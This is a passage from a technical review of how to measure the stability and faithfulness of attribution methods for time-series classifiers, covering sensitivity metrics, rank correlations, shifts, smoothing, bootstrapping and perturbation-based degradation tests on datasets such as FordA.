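Max-sensitivity cannot fall as the radius grows, because a larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. The same-class condition complicates this, because more draws change the class at a larger radius, and the test discards them. If two methods are tested on the same draws, the same ones are discarded for both. Different draws may be discarded for two classifiers, so a study should report how many it discarded.

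"Radius" can also mean either the maximum change to each input value or the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of document models, and *FRInGe* both draw uniform noise between −r and r for each input value. For a series of 500 points and r = 0.02, the noise has a typical Euclidean length of 0.26, about 13 times the stated radius. With the same r, this length would be larger for a longer series.

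The largest distance in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. If one perturbation in a hundred makes the attribution jump, ten draws will miss every such perturbation 90% of the time, and 50 draws will miss them 61% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes about 300 draws. *FRInGe*, which uses ten draws, therefore calls its score an approximation, not an exact worst-case bound.

A deliberate search finds worse cases than random draws do. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new perturbation based on the results so far. For a photograph of a dog, they found a nearly identical image to which the network gave almost the same probability (0.7307 instead of 0.7308) but whose saliency map looked very different. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that adversarial manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction.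 A low score from ten random draws therefore does not show that an attribution method resists tampering.

Methods need the same number of draws for a fair comparison, since a longer search tends to find a higher maximum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. The smaller number should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable, so it can't explain why they came out less stable than the gradient-based methods.

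The scale of the scores can matter more than any of these settings. In the two-peak example, the same swap gives these ratios:

| Method | Ratio with raw scores | Ratio with each attribution rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 100 | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 100 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 1.4 |

Occlusion looks as stable as Shapley values when raw scores are compared, but only because its scores are tiny. All of its attribution moves from one peak to the other, as it does for saliency. *FRInGe* rescales attributions so that its score reflects their structure and not their size. However, a rescaled measure misses changes in overall strength, so the distance is zero if every score halves.

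### What tests on time series have found

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, compared twelve attribution methods on six datasets, including FordA, using a version of the AlexNet image network adapted to time series. Sensitivity took so much computation that they measured it for only one series per dataset. They reported that perturbation-based methods, such as occlusion, were 30.9% better on average. FordA showed the largest difference between methods, at 42.1%.

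These percentages are hard to match to the scores in their table. On FordA, the four methods they class as perturbation-based average 0.03 and the five gradient-based methods average 0.27, a reduction of 89%. Two extreme results account for most of this gap. GradientSHAP scores 1.04, while Dynamask, which learns a mask of ones and zeros, scores exactly 0 because a binary mask doesn't reflect small changes. Without these two, the averages are 0.04 and 0.07.

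The result also depends on how Mercier and colleagues grouped the methods. They put LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling in a separate "miscellaneous" group, although all three perturb the input. These methods score 0.70, 0.89 and 0.55 on FordA. If we count them as perturbation-based, that group averages 0.32, worse than the gradient-based methods. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. LIME and KernelSHAP do badly in both studies, probably in part because of their random sampling. The advantage is limited to occlusion and similar methods that systematically overwrite parts of the series.

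A larger test by the same group, reported in *TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022), supports this narrower claim. It used an InceptionTime network and 17 datasets, with ten perturbations for each of 100 series per dataset. The table compares its scores with those of the earlier study, and lower scores mean more stable attributions. Feature ablation replaces parts of the input with a baseline value. Guided backpropagation is a variant of saliency that keeps only positive gradients.

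| Method | FordA, one series (AlexNet) | FordA, 100 series (InceptionTime) | Average of 17 datasets (InceptionTime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| Feature ablation | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.064 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.117 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.145 |
| LIME | 0.697 | 0.169 | 0.218 |

TimeREISE, the method the paper introduces, averaged 0.053. It masks random stretches of the series at several levels of detail and combines the results into a smooth curve. Some individual results don't follow the averages. On road surface recordings, for example, Integrated Gradients scored 0.036 and guided backpropagation 0.286.

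Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) built *XTSC-Bench*, a benchmark of 60 single-channel and 60 multichannel synthetic datasets, using the same kind of generator as Ismail and colleagues. They measured the maximum and average sensitivity of explanations for a convolutional network and an LSTM, keeping only classifiers with an accuracy above 90%. On single-channel data, they found perturbation-based methods less sensitive than example-based ones, which explain a prediction by showing a similar series with a different outcome. They explain this by saying that gradients depend on the model's inner workings, but that would be a reason to expect a difference from gradient-based methods, not example-based ones. They conclude that no approach dominated the plain gradient and perturbation methods, so their benchmark only weakly supports the ranking in the table above.

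An example from Höllig and colleagues shows why low sensitivity isn't enough. A perturbation-based explanation stayed identical after the noise but highlighted the wrong part of the series. A gradient-based explanation changed but agreed better with the known signal, and they preferred it.

In *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations*, Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2022) designed sensitivity measures specifically for time series. They explained a network that recognises emotional states from body sensors, using the WESAD and MAHNOB-HCI datasets. Most of their tests used windows of 30 time steps. They perturbed only the first half of a window to measure "long-term" sensitivity and only the second half to measure "short-term" sensitivity, and calculated a maximum and an average for each. The comparison also included up to 20 real training series within the radius that had the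 same predicted class. Using real neighbours avoids artificial noise, but two people can show signs of stress in different ways, so their attributions may legitimately differ.

Their definition of the maximum is flawed because it sets the distance to zero when no perturbed series or training neighbour meets the conditions. A series that could not be tested therefore counts as perfectly stable.

Long-term and short-term sensitivity were similar in most settings. Windows of 60 steps gave lower sensitivity than windows of 30. Sensitivity differed most between methods. The maximum measure averaged about 12.5 for SmoothGrad on WESAD and 3.0 on MAHNOB-HCI, but less than 1.0 for Integrated Gradients and LIME. Fouladgar and colleagues suggest that this is because SmoothGrad produces larger scores. That would explain why Agarwal and colleagues, who used percentage changes, found SmoothGrad the most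 stable method.

They also varied the standard deviation of the perturbation from 0.001 to 0.1. On WESAD, this changed the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients but hardly changed that of LIME or SmoothGrad. LIME and SmoothGrad both draw random samples (50 and 20 in this study), and I suspect that most of their measured sensitivity comes from those draws rather than from the perturbation, since a hundredfold increase in its standard deviation had so little effect.

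More recent work on time series has done little to confirm or revise the ranking of standard methods. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series*, for example, tested only its own network's segment-level explanations under noise. The best comparison of occlusion, gradients and LIME on real series is therefore still the one from 2022, which comes from researchers promoting a competing method.

### Why smoothing lowers sensitivity

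Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed say occlusion and TimeREISE are stable because they smooth their attributions. These methods spread credit over a window of neighbouring points, so a small change at one point has less effect. To check this explanation, they measured how much the attribution score changes from each time step to the next. The six methods ranked in the same order on this measure as on average sensitivity, with TimeREISE the smoothest and LIME the most jagged.

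SmoothGrad smooths differently, by averaging the attribution over noisy copies of the whole input. Two similar recordings have nearly the same set of noisy copies, so their averages are close even if the gradient jumps somewhere between them. Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed attribution is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original attribution over the same neighbourhood.

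For the two peaks, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.05 changes the saliency scores from (1, 0) to (0.56, 0.44). After the swap they are (0.44, 0.56), so the ratio falls from 100 to about 11. These values assume an unlimited number of noisy copies. With only 20 copies, each score has a random error of about 0.11, which is about as large as the change the test is supposed to measure.

Smoothing has an obvious cost. The model's output at (1.00, 0.99) responds only to the first peak, but the smoothed scores give the second peak 44% of the credit. Whether this makes the attribution less faithful depends on the size of the changes it should explain. Yeh and colleagues measure this with infidelity. For a perturbation I, they multiply each score by the change at its time point, add up the results and compare the total with the actual change in the output:

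INFD = E[(I · Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here E is the average over perturbations, and lower values are better. If I is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, smoothing cuts the infidelity in the two-peak example from 0.0020 to 0.0010. Perturbations of this size often cross the border, so scores that give credit to both peaks predict the output better. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the perturbations almost never reach the border, so the original scores are practically exact. The smoothed scores have a squared error of about 40% of the mean squared change in the output.

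Yeh and colleagues also give general conditions under which smoothing reduces infidelity. They bound the smoothed attribution's infidelity by the average infidelity in the neighbourhood times C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁), so smoothing helps if this factor is below 1. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, C₂ must be below 0.6 to meet this condition. C₁ is small if the model responds similarly to the perturbations throughout the neighbourhood while the attribution's predictions are far off. C₂ is small if the attribution's errors point in different directions and cancel out when averaged. The paper's stated condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2, is too loose because the factor is positive only if C₁ is below ¼.

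In experiments by Yeh and colleagues, smoothing helped a lot on handwritten digits and less elsewhere. For plain gradients on digits, it reduced max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For gradients multiplied by the input on small colour photographs, it left max-sensitivity at 1.15 and reduced infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94. Yeh and colleagues recommend only modest smoothing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of desirable properties of explanations, likewise warns that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, and notes that Yeh and colleagues' guarantee depends on assumptions.

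More smoothing noise doesn't always lower measured sensitivity. On WESAD, Fouladgar and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's sensitivity rose as the noise level increased from 0.5 to 1.0 to 2.0. They used only 20 noisy copies, so stronger noise may have made the average more erratic. A user who wants smoother attributions should choose a noise level no larger than the variation they consider meaningless, use enough copies for repeated runs to agree, and check infidelity with perturbations of the size they care about.

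## Comparing two attributions by correlation and overlap

Unlike a Euclidean distance, a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The tester runs the small-perturbation test as before, but correlates the 500 new scores with the 500 old ones instead of measuring the distance between them. Averaging these correlations over draws and recordings gives a stability score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for unrelated attributions.

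Ghorbani and colleagues compared attributions for photographs using Spearman's correlation and the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) replaced Spearman's correlation with Kendall's, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists all three measures as in use. Schlegel and Keim included correlation in their Attribution Stability Indicator for time series.

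*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) found that attributions at the same distance from an original attribution could have drastically different Kendall correlations with it. For example, if the original scores are (4, 3, 2, 1), both (8, 3, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 1, 2) differ from them by a total of 4, but the first keeps the ranking (a Kendall correlation of 1) and the second reverses the order of two pairs (0.33).

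### What each measure leaves out

For attributions a (before) and b (after), with means ā and b̄, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding the same number to all of them leaves r unchanged. Ignoring an added constant is a drawback for signed scores. The attributions (1, 2, 3) and (−2, −1, 0) have a Pearson correlation of 1, although every point supports the predicted class in the first and none does in the second. Very large scores also dominate the result. If one time point scores 50 in both attributions and the other 499 scores are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, r is still about 0.83.

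Cosine similarity uses the same formula without subtracting the means, so it does distinguish (1, 2, 3) from (−2, −1, 0), giving −0.48. But after some kinds of rescaling, it can be high even for unrelated attributions. For example, two unrelated lists of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. *Unified Time Series Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Bragança, 2025) rescales attributions to run from 0 to 1 and lists cosine similarity among the measures for comparing them.

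Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. It ignores the spacing between scores, so (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 100) count as identical. Kendall's correlation also ignores spacing. It looks at every pair of time points, counts the pairs in the same order in both attributions (C) and the pairs in opposite order (D), and divides the difference by the total number of pairs:

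τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A Kendall correlation of 0.8 therefore means that 90% of the pairs kept their order, if there are no ties. Formulas can differ between papers, so it helps to check which one a paper used. The one printed in *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) counts only the pairs in which the earlier feature has the higher score in both attributions, so an attribution that rises steadily from left to right would score 0 when compared with itself.

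Top-k intersection over union is the number of points in both top-k sets divided by the number in at least one. It ignores the order within the top k and everything below rank k. Some papers divide the number of shared points by k instead, which gives higher values. If two top-3 sets share two points, the first version gives 2/4 and the second gives 2/3.

Rank correlation over the whole series and overlap at the top can give opposite verdicts on the same change. These values are for an attribution of 500 points without ties:

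| Change to the attribution | Spearman | Top-20 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 lowest-ranked points change places at random | 0.12 | 1 |
| The top 20 points swap ranks with the next 20 | 0.999 | 0 |
| The top 20 points change places among themselves | 0.9999 | 1 |

The first change would hardly matter to a mechanic, since it only reorders irrelevant points. The second replaces every point the mechanic would look at. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), a study of text classifiers, explains that Spearman's and Kendall's correlations treat a swap between the top two features exactly like a swap between the bottom two. Either swap affects the correlation less as the list gets longer.

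The gap also appears in real measurements. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) compared the SHAP scores of network traffic records before and after perturbing them. For XGBoost, a classifier that adds up many small decision trees, the median Spearman correlation was 0.967. The median overlap of the top five features was only 0.667, meaning one of the five had dropped out. Reporting both measures, with the overlap at two or three values of k, helps catch changes that one measure alone could miss.

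Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random sets of k points out of n share k²/n points on average, so random top-50 sets from a 500-point engine recording share five on average. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) used the top half of the words in a text, so even unrelated attributions would share half of their top words on average.

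### Ties and signs

Attribution methods that score whole segments produce many tied points. Spearman's correlation gives tied points their average rank, which works well enough, but a popular shortcut based on squared rank differences is exact only without ties. The Kendall formula above counts tied pairs as neither agreement nor disagreement, so an attribution with ties does not correlate perfectly with itself. For example, seven of the ten points in the attribution (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) score zero, and 22 of its 45 pairs are tied, so its correlation with itself is just 0.51. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties and gives 1.

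Ties can also inflate top-k overlap. Only three points in the example have scores above zero, so a top-5 set must include two arbitrary zeros. If the pattern moves one step to the right and the software fills the empty places with the earliest zeros, the top-5 overlap is 0.67, against 0.5 for the top three, because both top-5 sets include the same two zeros. A sensible k is no larger than the number of points with non-zero scores. If all the scores in an attribution are equal, there is no ranking, and every correlation is undefined. A study should report how often this happens.

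With signed scores, the tester must choose whether to rank time points by value or by absolute value. For the scores (−3, 1, 2), the third point has the highest value, but the first has the largest effect. If a perturbation reversed every sign, Spearman's correlation would be −1 for the signed scores and 1 for their absolute values.

Tolay used Spearman's correlation on absolute scores and cosine similarity on signed ones. For a decision tree, the mean Spearman correlation was almost the same for attacks (0.982) and harmless traffic (0.980), but the mean cosine similarity was lower for attacks (0.909) than for harmless traffic (0.999). Using both measures helps because ranks alone would have made the explanations of attacks look as stable as those of harmless traffic.

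*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations* also sets negative Spearman correlations to zero, arguing that they make no sense in this setting and lower the average. I disagree, because unrelated attributions produce both negative and positive correlations by chance, and setting only the negative ones to zero raises their average above zero.

### When the pattern moves

If the fault appears one step later in the series, a correct attribution changes from (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). These are the scores for comparing the two lists position by position, with tau-b as the Kendall correlation:

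| Position of the new attribution | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by one step | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Moved by two steps | −0.18 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.2 |
| Moved back into line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After a shift of two steps, the Pearson correlation is negative, although the attribution has followed the fault exactly. A method that kept highlighting the fault's old position would score 1 on every measure. Pointwise comparison therefore scores an attribution that ignores a shift above one that correctly follows it. The problem is worst for narrow peaks, since a shift of one or two steps hardly changes the scores for a block of 100 points.

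*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) uses an electrocardiogram to make the same point for models whose output doesn't depend on when the heartbeat occurs.

Undoing the shift before comparing avoids this penalty. *The Weighting Game* (2022) does the equivalent for images. It applies the same transformation to the original saliency map as to the image, then calculates Spearman's correlation. For classifiers that read a long recording through overlapping windows, *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) compares the scores that the same moment receives in different windows. Matching the scores by timestamp aligns them, so any remaining difference comes from where the window was cut.

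A shift that the tester created is easy to undo, and doing so loses few time points. In a series of 500 points, a shift of three steps leaves 497 to compare. If the shift is unknown, the tester should estimate it from the recordings. Choosing the shift that gives the highest correlation between the attributions would make any method look more stable than it is.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) can compare two attributions without a known shift between them. It matches each point of one list to one or more points of the other, always moving forward in time, and picks the matching with the smallest total squared difference. Löffler and colleagues used it to compare the attributions of different series from the same class. For this, the important features must occur in the same order in each series, but not necessarily at the same time. They warn against comparing the scores across datasets and note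 that FordA recordings don't necessarily share stable features.

Because of this flexibility, DTW can miss real movement. The example attribution has a DTW distance of 0 from its copies shifted by one and two steps, as it should. However, it also has a distance of 0 from (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0), whose peak is four steps later. If the recording itself hasn't moved, that attribution points to the wrong place. DTW also ignores stretching, so the distance to (0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0), which has a wider peak, is 0 too.

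Limiting the time between matched points reduces this problem. With a limit of two steps, the distance to the copy shifted by four steps rises from 0 to 4.5, close to the 4.7 given by pointwise comparison. A stricter solution computes the warping from the two recordings and applies it to the attributions. The comparison then allows for movement of the signal but still counts movement of the attribution relative to the signal.

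Neither remedy suits a test that only adds noise, because noise doesn't move the pattern. For heartbeat recordings, Bragança uses DTW to compare attributions from different models, but pointwise measures to test the effect of noise. LIME and saliency maps were more sensitive to noise and other perturbations than SHAP was.

A tester can also report the movement as a separate number. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), which studies medical images, measures overlap, Pearson correlation and how far a heat map's centre of mass moves. In the example, the centre moves from time step 4 to time step 5, which describes the change better than a correlation of 0.41. If there are several peaks, though, the centre can stay in place while the peaks exchange heights.

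### Chance agreement between smooth attributions

Two smooth attributions can have a correlation of 0.5 by chance, so that value may not be evidence of stability. When neighbouring scores are nearly equal, 500 scores provide fewer than 500 independent comparisons. For example, if each attribution has one broad peak and both peaks happen to lie in the same half of the series, the attributions agree at hundreds of points.

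If two unrelated attributions each consist of 500 independent random scores, their Pearson correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.045. If each attribution is instead a moving average of such scores over 50 points, the typical difference is about 0.26, as if there were only 15 independent points. Roughly one pair in twenty then has a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. The usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent points, so its p-values are far too small for smoothed attributions.

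Integrated Gradients scores can also agree because each includes the point's distance from the baseline, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), as a factor, and small noise barely changes it. Points far from the baseline therefore tend to get large absolute scores both before and after noise is added, even if the gradients are unrelated. If the measurements and the two sets of gradients are independent and normally distributed, and the baseline is zero, the logarithms of the absolute scores before and after have a correlation of 0.5.

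A tester can estimate the chance level by correlating attributions that the same method produces for different recordings of the same class. If these correlate at 0.6, an average correlation of 0.7 under noise is weak evidence of stability. Shuffling the individual scores would underestimate the chance level, because it would destroy the smoothness that causes the chance agreement.

### Recordings as the statistical unit

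Testing 100 recordings with ten perturbations each produces 1,000 correlations, but they are not independent. If a recording lies near a point where the gradient jumps, many of its ten perturbations will change the attribution, while perhaps none will if it lies far from any such point. If half of the variance in the correlations comes from differences between recordings, the 1,000 values carry about as much information as 182 independent ones, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be less than half as wide as it should be.

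Tolay's study handles this correctly. It took 100 records of network traffic, half of them attacks, and generated ten perturbed copies of each. A copy counted only if the predicted class stayed the same and the estimated probability of an attack changed by no more than 0.05. For each classifier, Tolay kept at most five copies per record and calculated the uncertainty in three steps:

1. Average each stability measure over the accepted copies of a record, so that every record contributes one value.
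2. Draw records at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original one, and calculate its mean.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

This procedure is called a bootstrap. Averaging by record also keeps records with many accepted copies from counting more than records near a decision boundary, which may have only one or two.

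The mean top-5 overlap was 0.885 for a random forest (95% interval 0.863 to 0.907), 0.866 for a decision tree (0.845 to 0.886) and 0.783 for XGBoost (0.763 to 0.804). XGBoost's explanations were clearly less stable on this measure, while the intervals for the other two overlap. Since all three classifiers were tested on the same records, bootstrapping the per-record differences between them would give a more precise comparison.

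Each record in Tolay's data is a list of 39 traffic statistics with no time order, so the results don't cover shifts or smooth attributions. The resampling method is still easy to apply to time series by resampling the original series instead of records. If a study cuts many windows from one long recording, the windows aren't independent, so the tester should resample whole recordings, machines or patients.

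### CoLaX under noise, scaling and shifts

CoLaX, the segment-based method of Zhang and colleagues, trains a separate network to find segments of the series that resemble learned patterns, taking the rest of the series into account. Time points outside these segments score zero, and each point inside gets the absolute Shapley value of its segment.

The four synthetic test datasets contain series of 800 time steps. The full results, for perturbations that left the predicted class unchanged, are averages over the datasets and perturbation levels:

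| Perturbation | Levels | Spearman | Top-k overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | standard deviation of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1 | 0.9885 | 0.8805 |
| Amplitude scaling | factor of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.2 | 0.9853 | 0.8417 |
| Shift | 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps | 0.9607 | 0.7225 |

Suppose an attribution highlights one block of 100 points out of 800 and scores everything else zero. If the block moves by one step, the Spearman correlation with the original attribution is 0.989. An average Spearman correlation of 0.9885 under noise is therefore a good result, equivalent to moving the block by about one step.

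If an attribution with the same block followed shifts of one, two, three and five steps perfectly, its average correlation with the original would be 0.969. With two such blocks it would be 0.963, almost the same as the 0.9607 that Zhang and colleagues measured. The lower correlation under shifts, like the lower overlap, may therefore only mean that the attribution followed the shift correctly. The published comparison is pointwise, so it can't show whether this is the explanation.

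Overlap under shifts also varied between datasets, from 0.65 to 0.80. It was higher on the two datasets where the decisive patterns have a larger amplitude. Ties complicate the overlap values, because points in the same segment can share a score. If k is smaller than the number of points tied for the top score, which of them count depends on how the software breaks ties.

The CoLaX paper compares the method with eight others on how well it finds the planted patterns, but not on stability. The most useful stability comparison would be with ShapeX, which CoLaX builds on and which also calculates Shapley values for segments. If ShapeX also scored 0.98 under noise, the stability would probably come from scoring segments and not from anything new in CoLaX. Testing Integrated Gradients or occlusion under the same perturbations, with intervals based on resampled series, would show how much more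 stable attributions are for segments than for single time points.

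## Perturbation analysis: overwriting the points an attribution ranks highest

An attribution that barely changes under noise, scaling or shifts may still highlight parts of the recording that the classifier ignores. Perturbation analysis destroys the highlighted parts and checks whether the classifier's output changes. For the engine recording with a probability of 0.93 for "abnormal", the procedure is:

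1. Compute the attribution of the original recording. The test never recomputes it.
2. Rank the 500 time points by score, and select either all points above a threshold, such as the 90th percentile, or the next few points in the ranking.
3. Overwrite the selected points with a replacement value, either one by one or as windows of neighbouring points.
4. Run the classifier on the altered recording and write down its output.
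5. Lower the threshold, or move down the ranking, and repeat from step 3. Some studies skip this step and overwrite only once.

In step 4, testers record whether the predicted class changes (a flip), accuracy over the whole test set, or the probability of the originally predicted class. Flips are easy to count but coarse. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.93 to 0.51 isn't a flip, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is. Accuracy depends on the true labels, so it is harder to interpret if the classifier makes many mistakes. Overwriting the points behind a wrong prediction can correct it, so a good attribution can raise accuracy on those series. The probability of the originally predicted class avoids both problems.

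The premise is that destroying what matters should hurt the classifier more than destroying what doesn't. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, write it as

qm(t) ≥ qm(tᵣ) > qm(t꜀)

where qm is a quality measure such as accuracy, t stands for the original series, tᵣ for series with randomly chosen points overwritten and t꜀ for series with the top-ranked points overwritten. A later paper, Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, prints a similar inequality the wrong way round. It has the accuracy on the original series as less than or equal to the accuracy on the overwritten ones, although the text around it says that accuracy should fall. Readers should reverse the sign.

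Overwriting the points that a correct attribution ranks highest can leave the output almost unchanged. The two-peak model outputs the larger of two peaks. For peaks of (1.00, 0.99), saliency correctly gives all the credit to the first. Overwriting that peak with zero lowers the output only to 0.99, the height of the second peak. Real classifiers can also have redundant evidence, for example if a fault causes several knocks in one recording.

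### From photographs to time series

The method comes from image recognition. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) traces it to "pixel flipping", an experiment on pictures of handwritten digits. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended it to colour photographs by overwriting regions in the order given by a heat map. It compared three attribution methods on three large photograph collections. The best was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network, keeping the total the same at every layer.

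According to Baer and colleagues, Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues were the first to apply the method to time series classifiers. They worried that a zero, which removes information from a photograph, might indicate an anomaly in sensor data. So besides overwriting single points with zero or with their "inverse" (the maximum minus the measurement), they tried changing whole subsequences, either by reversing the order of the measurements ("swap") or by replacing them all with their average ("mean").

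They tested five attribution methods on ten datasets, including FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices, and overwrote the points above a threshold such as the 90th percentile. As a control, they overwrote the same number of points chosen at random. These are the average changes in accuracy for a simple convolutional network, where a larger change is better:

| Ranking | Zero | Inverse | Swap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
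| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Saliency | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

When points were overwritten with the inverse, random points did as much damage as those chosen by saliency or DeepLIFT, and more than those chosen by LRP or LIME. Without this random baseline, DeepLIFT's result of 0.45 would have looked like a success. Overwriting with the mean separated the methods from chance much better.

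Results also varied between networks. On ResNet-based models, SHAP had the largest changes (0.29 to 0.40), while LIME did worse than random under all four strategies. On a recurrent network, DeepLIFT scored 0.00 four times, which looks like a technical failure. Schlegel and colleagues concluded that SHAP worked robustly for all models but called their results preliminary. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020), extended the test to seven strategies, three for single points and four for intervals.

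### The degradation score

When a tester overwrites more and more points, the probability of the original class traces a curve. Let Mᵢ be this probability after i steps in the order "most relevant first". *Analyzing Classifiers* summarises the curve by its average drop below the original output f(x):

A = (1/m) × Σ (f(x) − Mᵢ)

where m is the number of steps. The tester can also start with the least relevant points, which gives a second curve, Lᵢ, with its own average drop. Subtracting the second drop from the first cancels f(x) and leaves the degradation score:

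DS = (1/m) × Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)

This is the average gap between the two curves. Suppose we overwrite the engine recording 50 points at a time and stop halfway:

| Points overwritten | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Most relevant first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gap | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The gaps add up to 3.18, so the degradation score is 3.18 / 5 = 0.64.

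The score ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score means that overwriting the top-ranked points does more damage than overwriting the lowest-ranked ones, as it should. Zero means that the order makes no difference, and a negative score means that the lowest-ranked points matter more. If the test continues until every point is overwritten, both orders end with the same series and the last gap is zero, so the score can't quite reach 1.

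The second curve is necessary because an extreme replacement value can make the probability collapse whichever points we overwrite first. Suppose the value is 100 times larger than any measurement in the recording. If we start with the most relevant points, the probability might fall to 0.02 after the first step and then to 0. If we start with the least relevant points, it might fall to 0.06 and then to 0. The average drop for the first curve, A, is 0.93, compared with 0.68 in the table above, although the attribution is no better. The degradation score is 0.01, which correctly indicates that the test reveals almost nothing about the attribution.

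Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, give two more reasons for using both curves. A random ranking can produce a plausible-looking decline in the first curve, so a tester using only that curve needs a random control for comparison, whereas the degradation score of a random ranking is close to zero on average. The second curve, unlike the first, can also distinguish an attribution that is merely poor from one whose ranking is reversed, which a user can correct by reversing it again.

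A ranking can earn a positive degradation score without using any information about the classifier. For example, we could rank time points by their distance from zero and then overwrite them with zero. If the measurements follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the top 50 of 500 points account for about 44% of the signal's total squared size and the bottom 50 for about 0.05%. Overwriting the top points first therefore changes the signal far more, and will usually disrupt the classifier more, whatever it relies on. Scores from Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also depend partly on this distance. A ranking by distance from the replacement value takes very little computation and would be a more demanding control than a random ranking.

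The score also depends on how evenly the classifier relies on the points in the series. If a classifier relied equally on all 500 points, overwriting them in any order would lower its output at the same rate. The degradation score would then be zero for every ranking, even one from a correct attribution that scores all the points equally. So a score of 0.2 on one dataset may reflect a better attribution than 0.5 on another. The score is suited to comparing attribution methods on the same classifier and data.

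For signed scores, the tester should also report whether "least relevant" means the lowest value or the lowest absolute value. The lowest values belong to points that are evidence against the predicted class. Overwriting them can raise the probability above 0.93, which increases the degradation score.

### Flip counts on FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices

Schlegel and Keim tested seven attribution methods with 16 replacement strategies on three datasets. Nine strategies replaced single points with zero, the inverse, a random value or the mean of the series; the mean, maximum or minimum of the whole dataset; or a value far above or below anything in the data. The other seven made similar replacements in windows a tenth as long as the series.

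For each training series, Schlegel and Keim lowered the threshold for overwriting points from the 99th percentile of the attribution scores to the 25th and recorded when the predicted class changed. By the last step, they had overwritten at least three quarters of the points. The classifiers were small convolutional networks that had largely memorised the training data. Accuracy was 0.99 on the training series and 0.89 on the test series for FordA, and 0.99 and 0.70 for FordB. Schlegel and Keim welcomed the memorisation because they also wanted to find shortcuts that the networks had learned.

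This is part of their table for FordA, showing how many of the 3,601 series flipped:

| Replacement | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, single points | 1,744 | 1,746 | 2,029 | 1,743 |
| Dataset maximum, single points | 1,743 | 1,743 | 1,624 | 1,743 |
| Far too low, single points | 1,743 | 1,743 | 1,636 | 1,743 |
| Zero, windows | 1,743 | 1,789 | 1,807 | 1,743 |
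| Far too low, windows | 2,088 | 1,768 | 1,639 | 2,049 |
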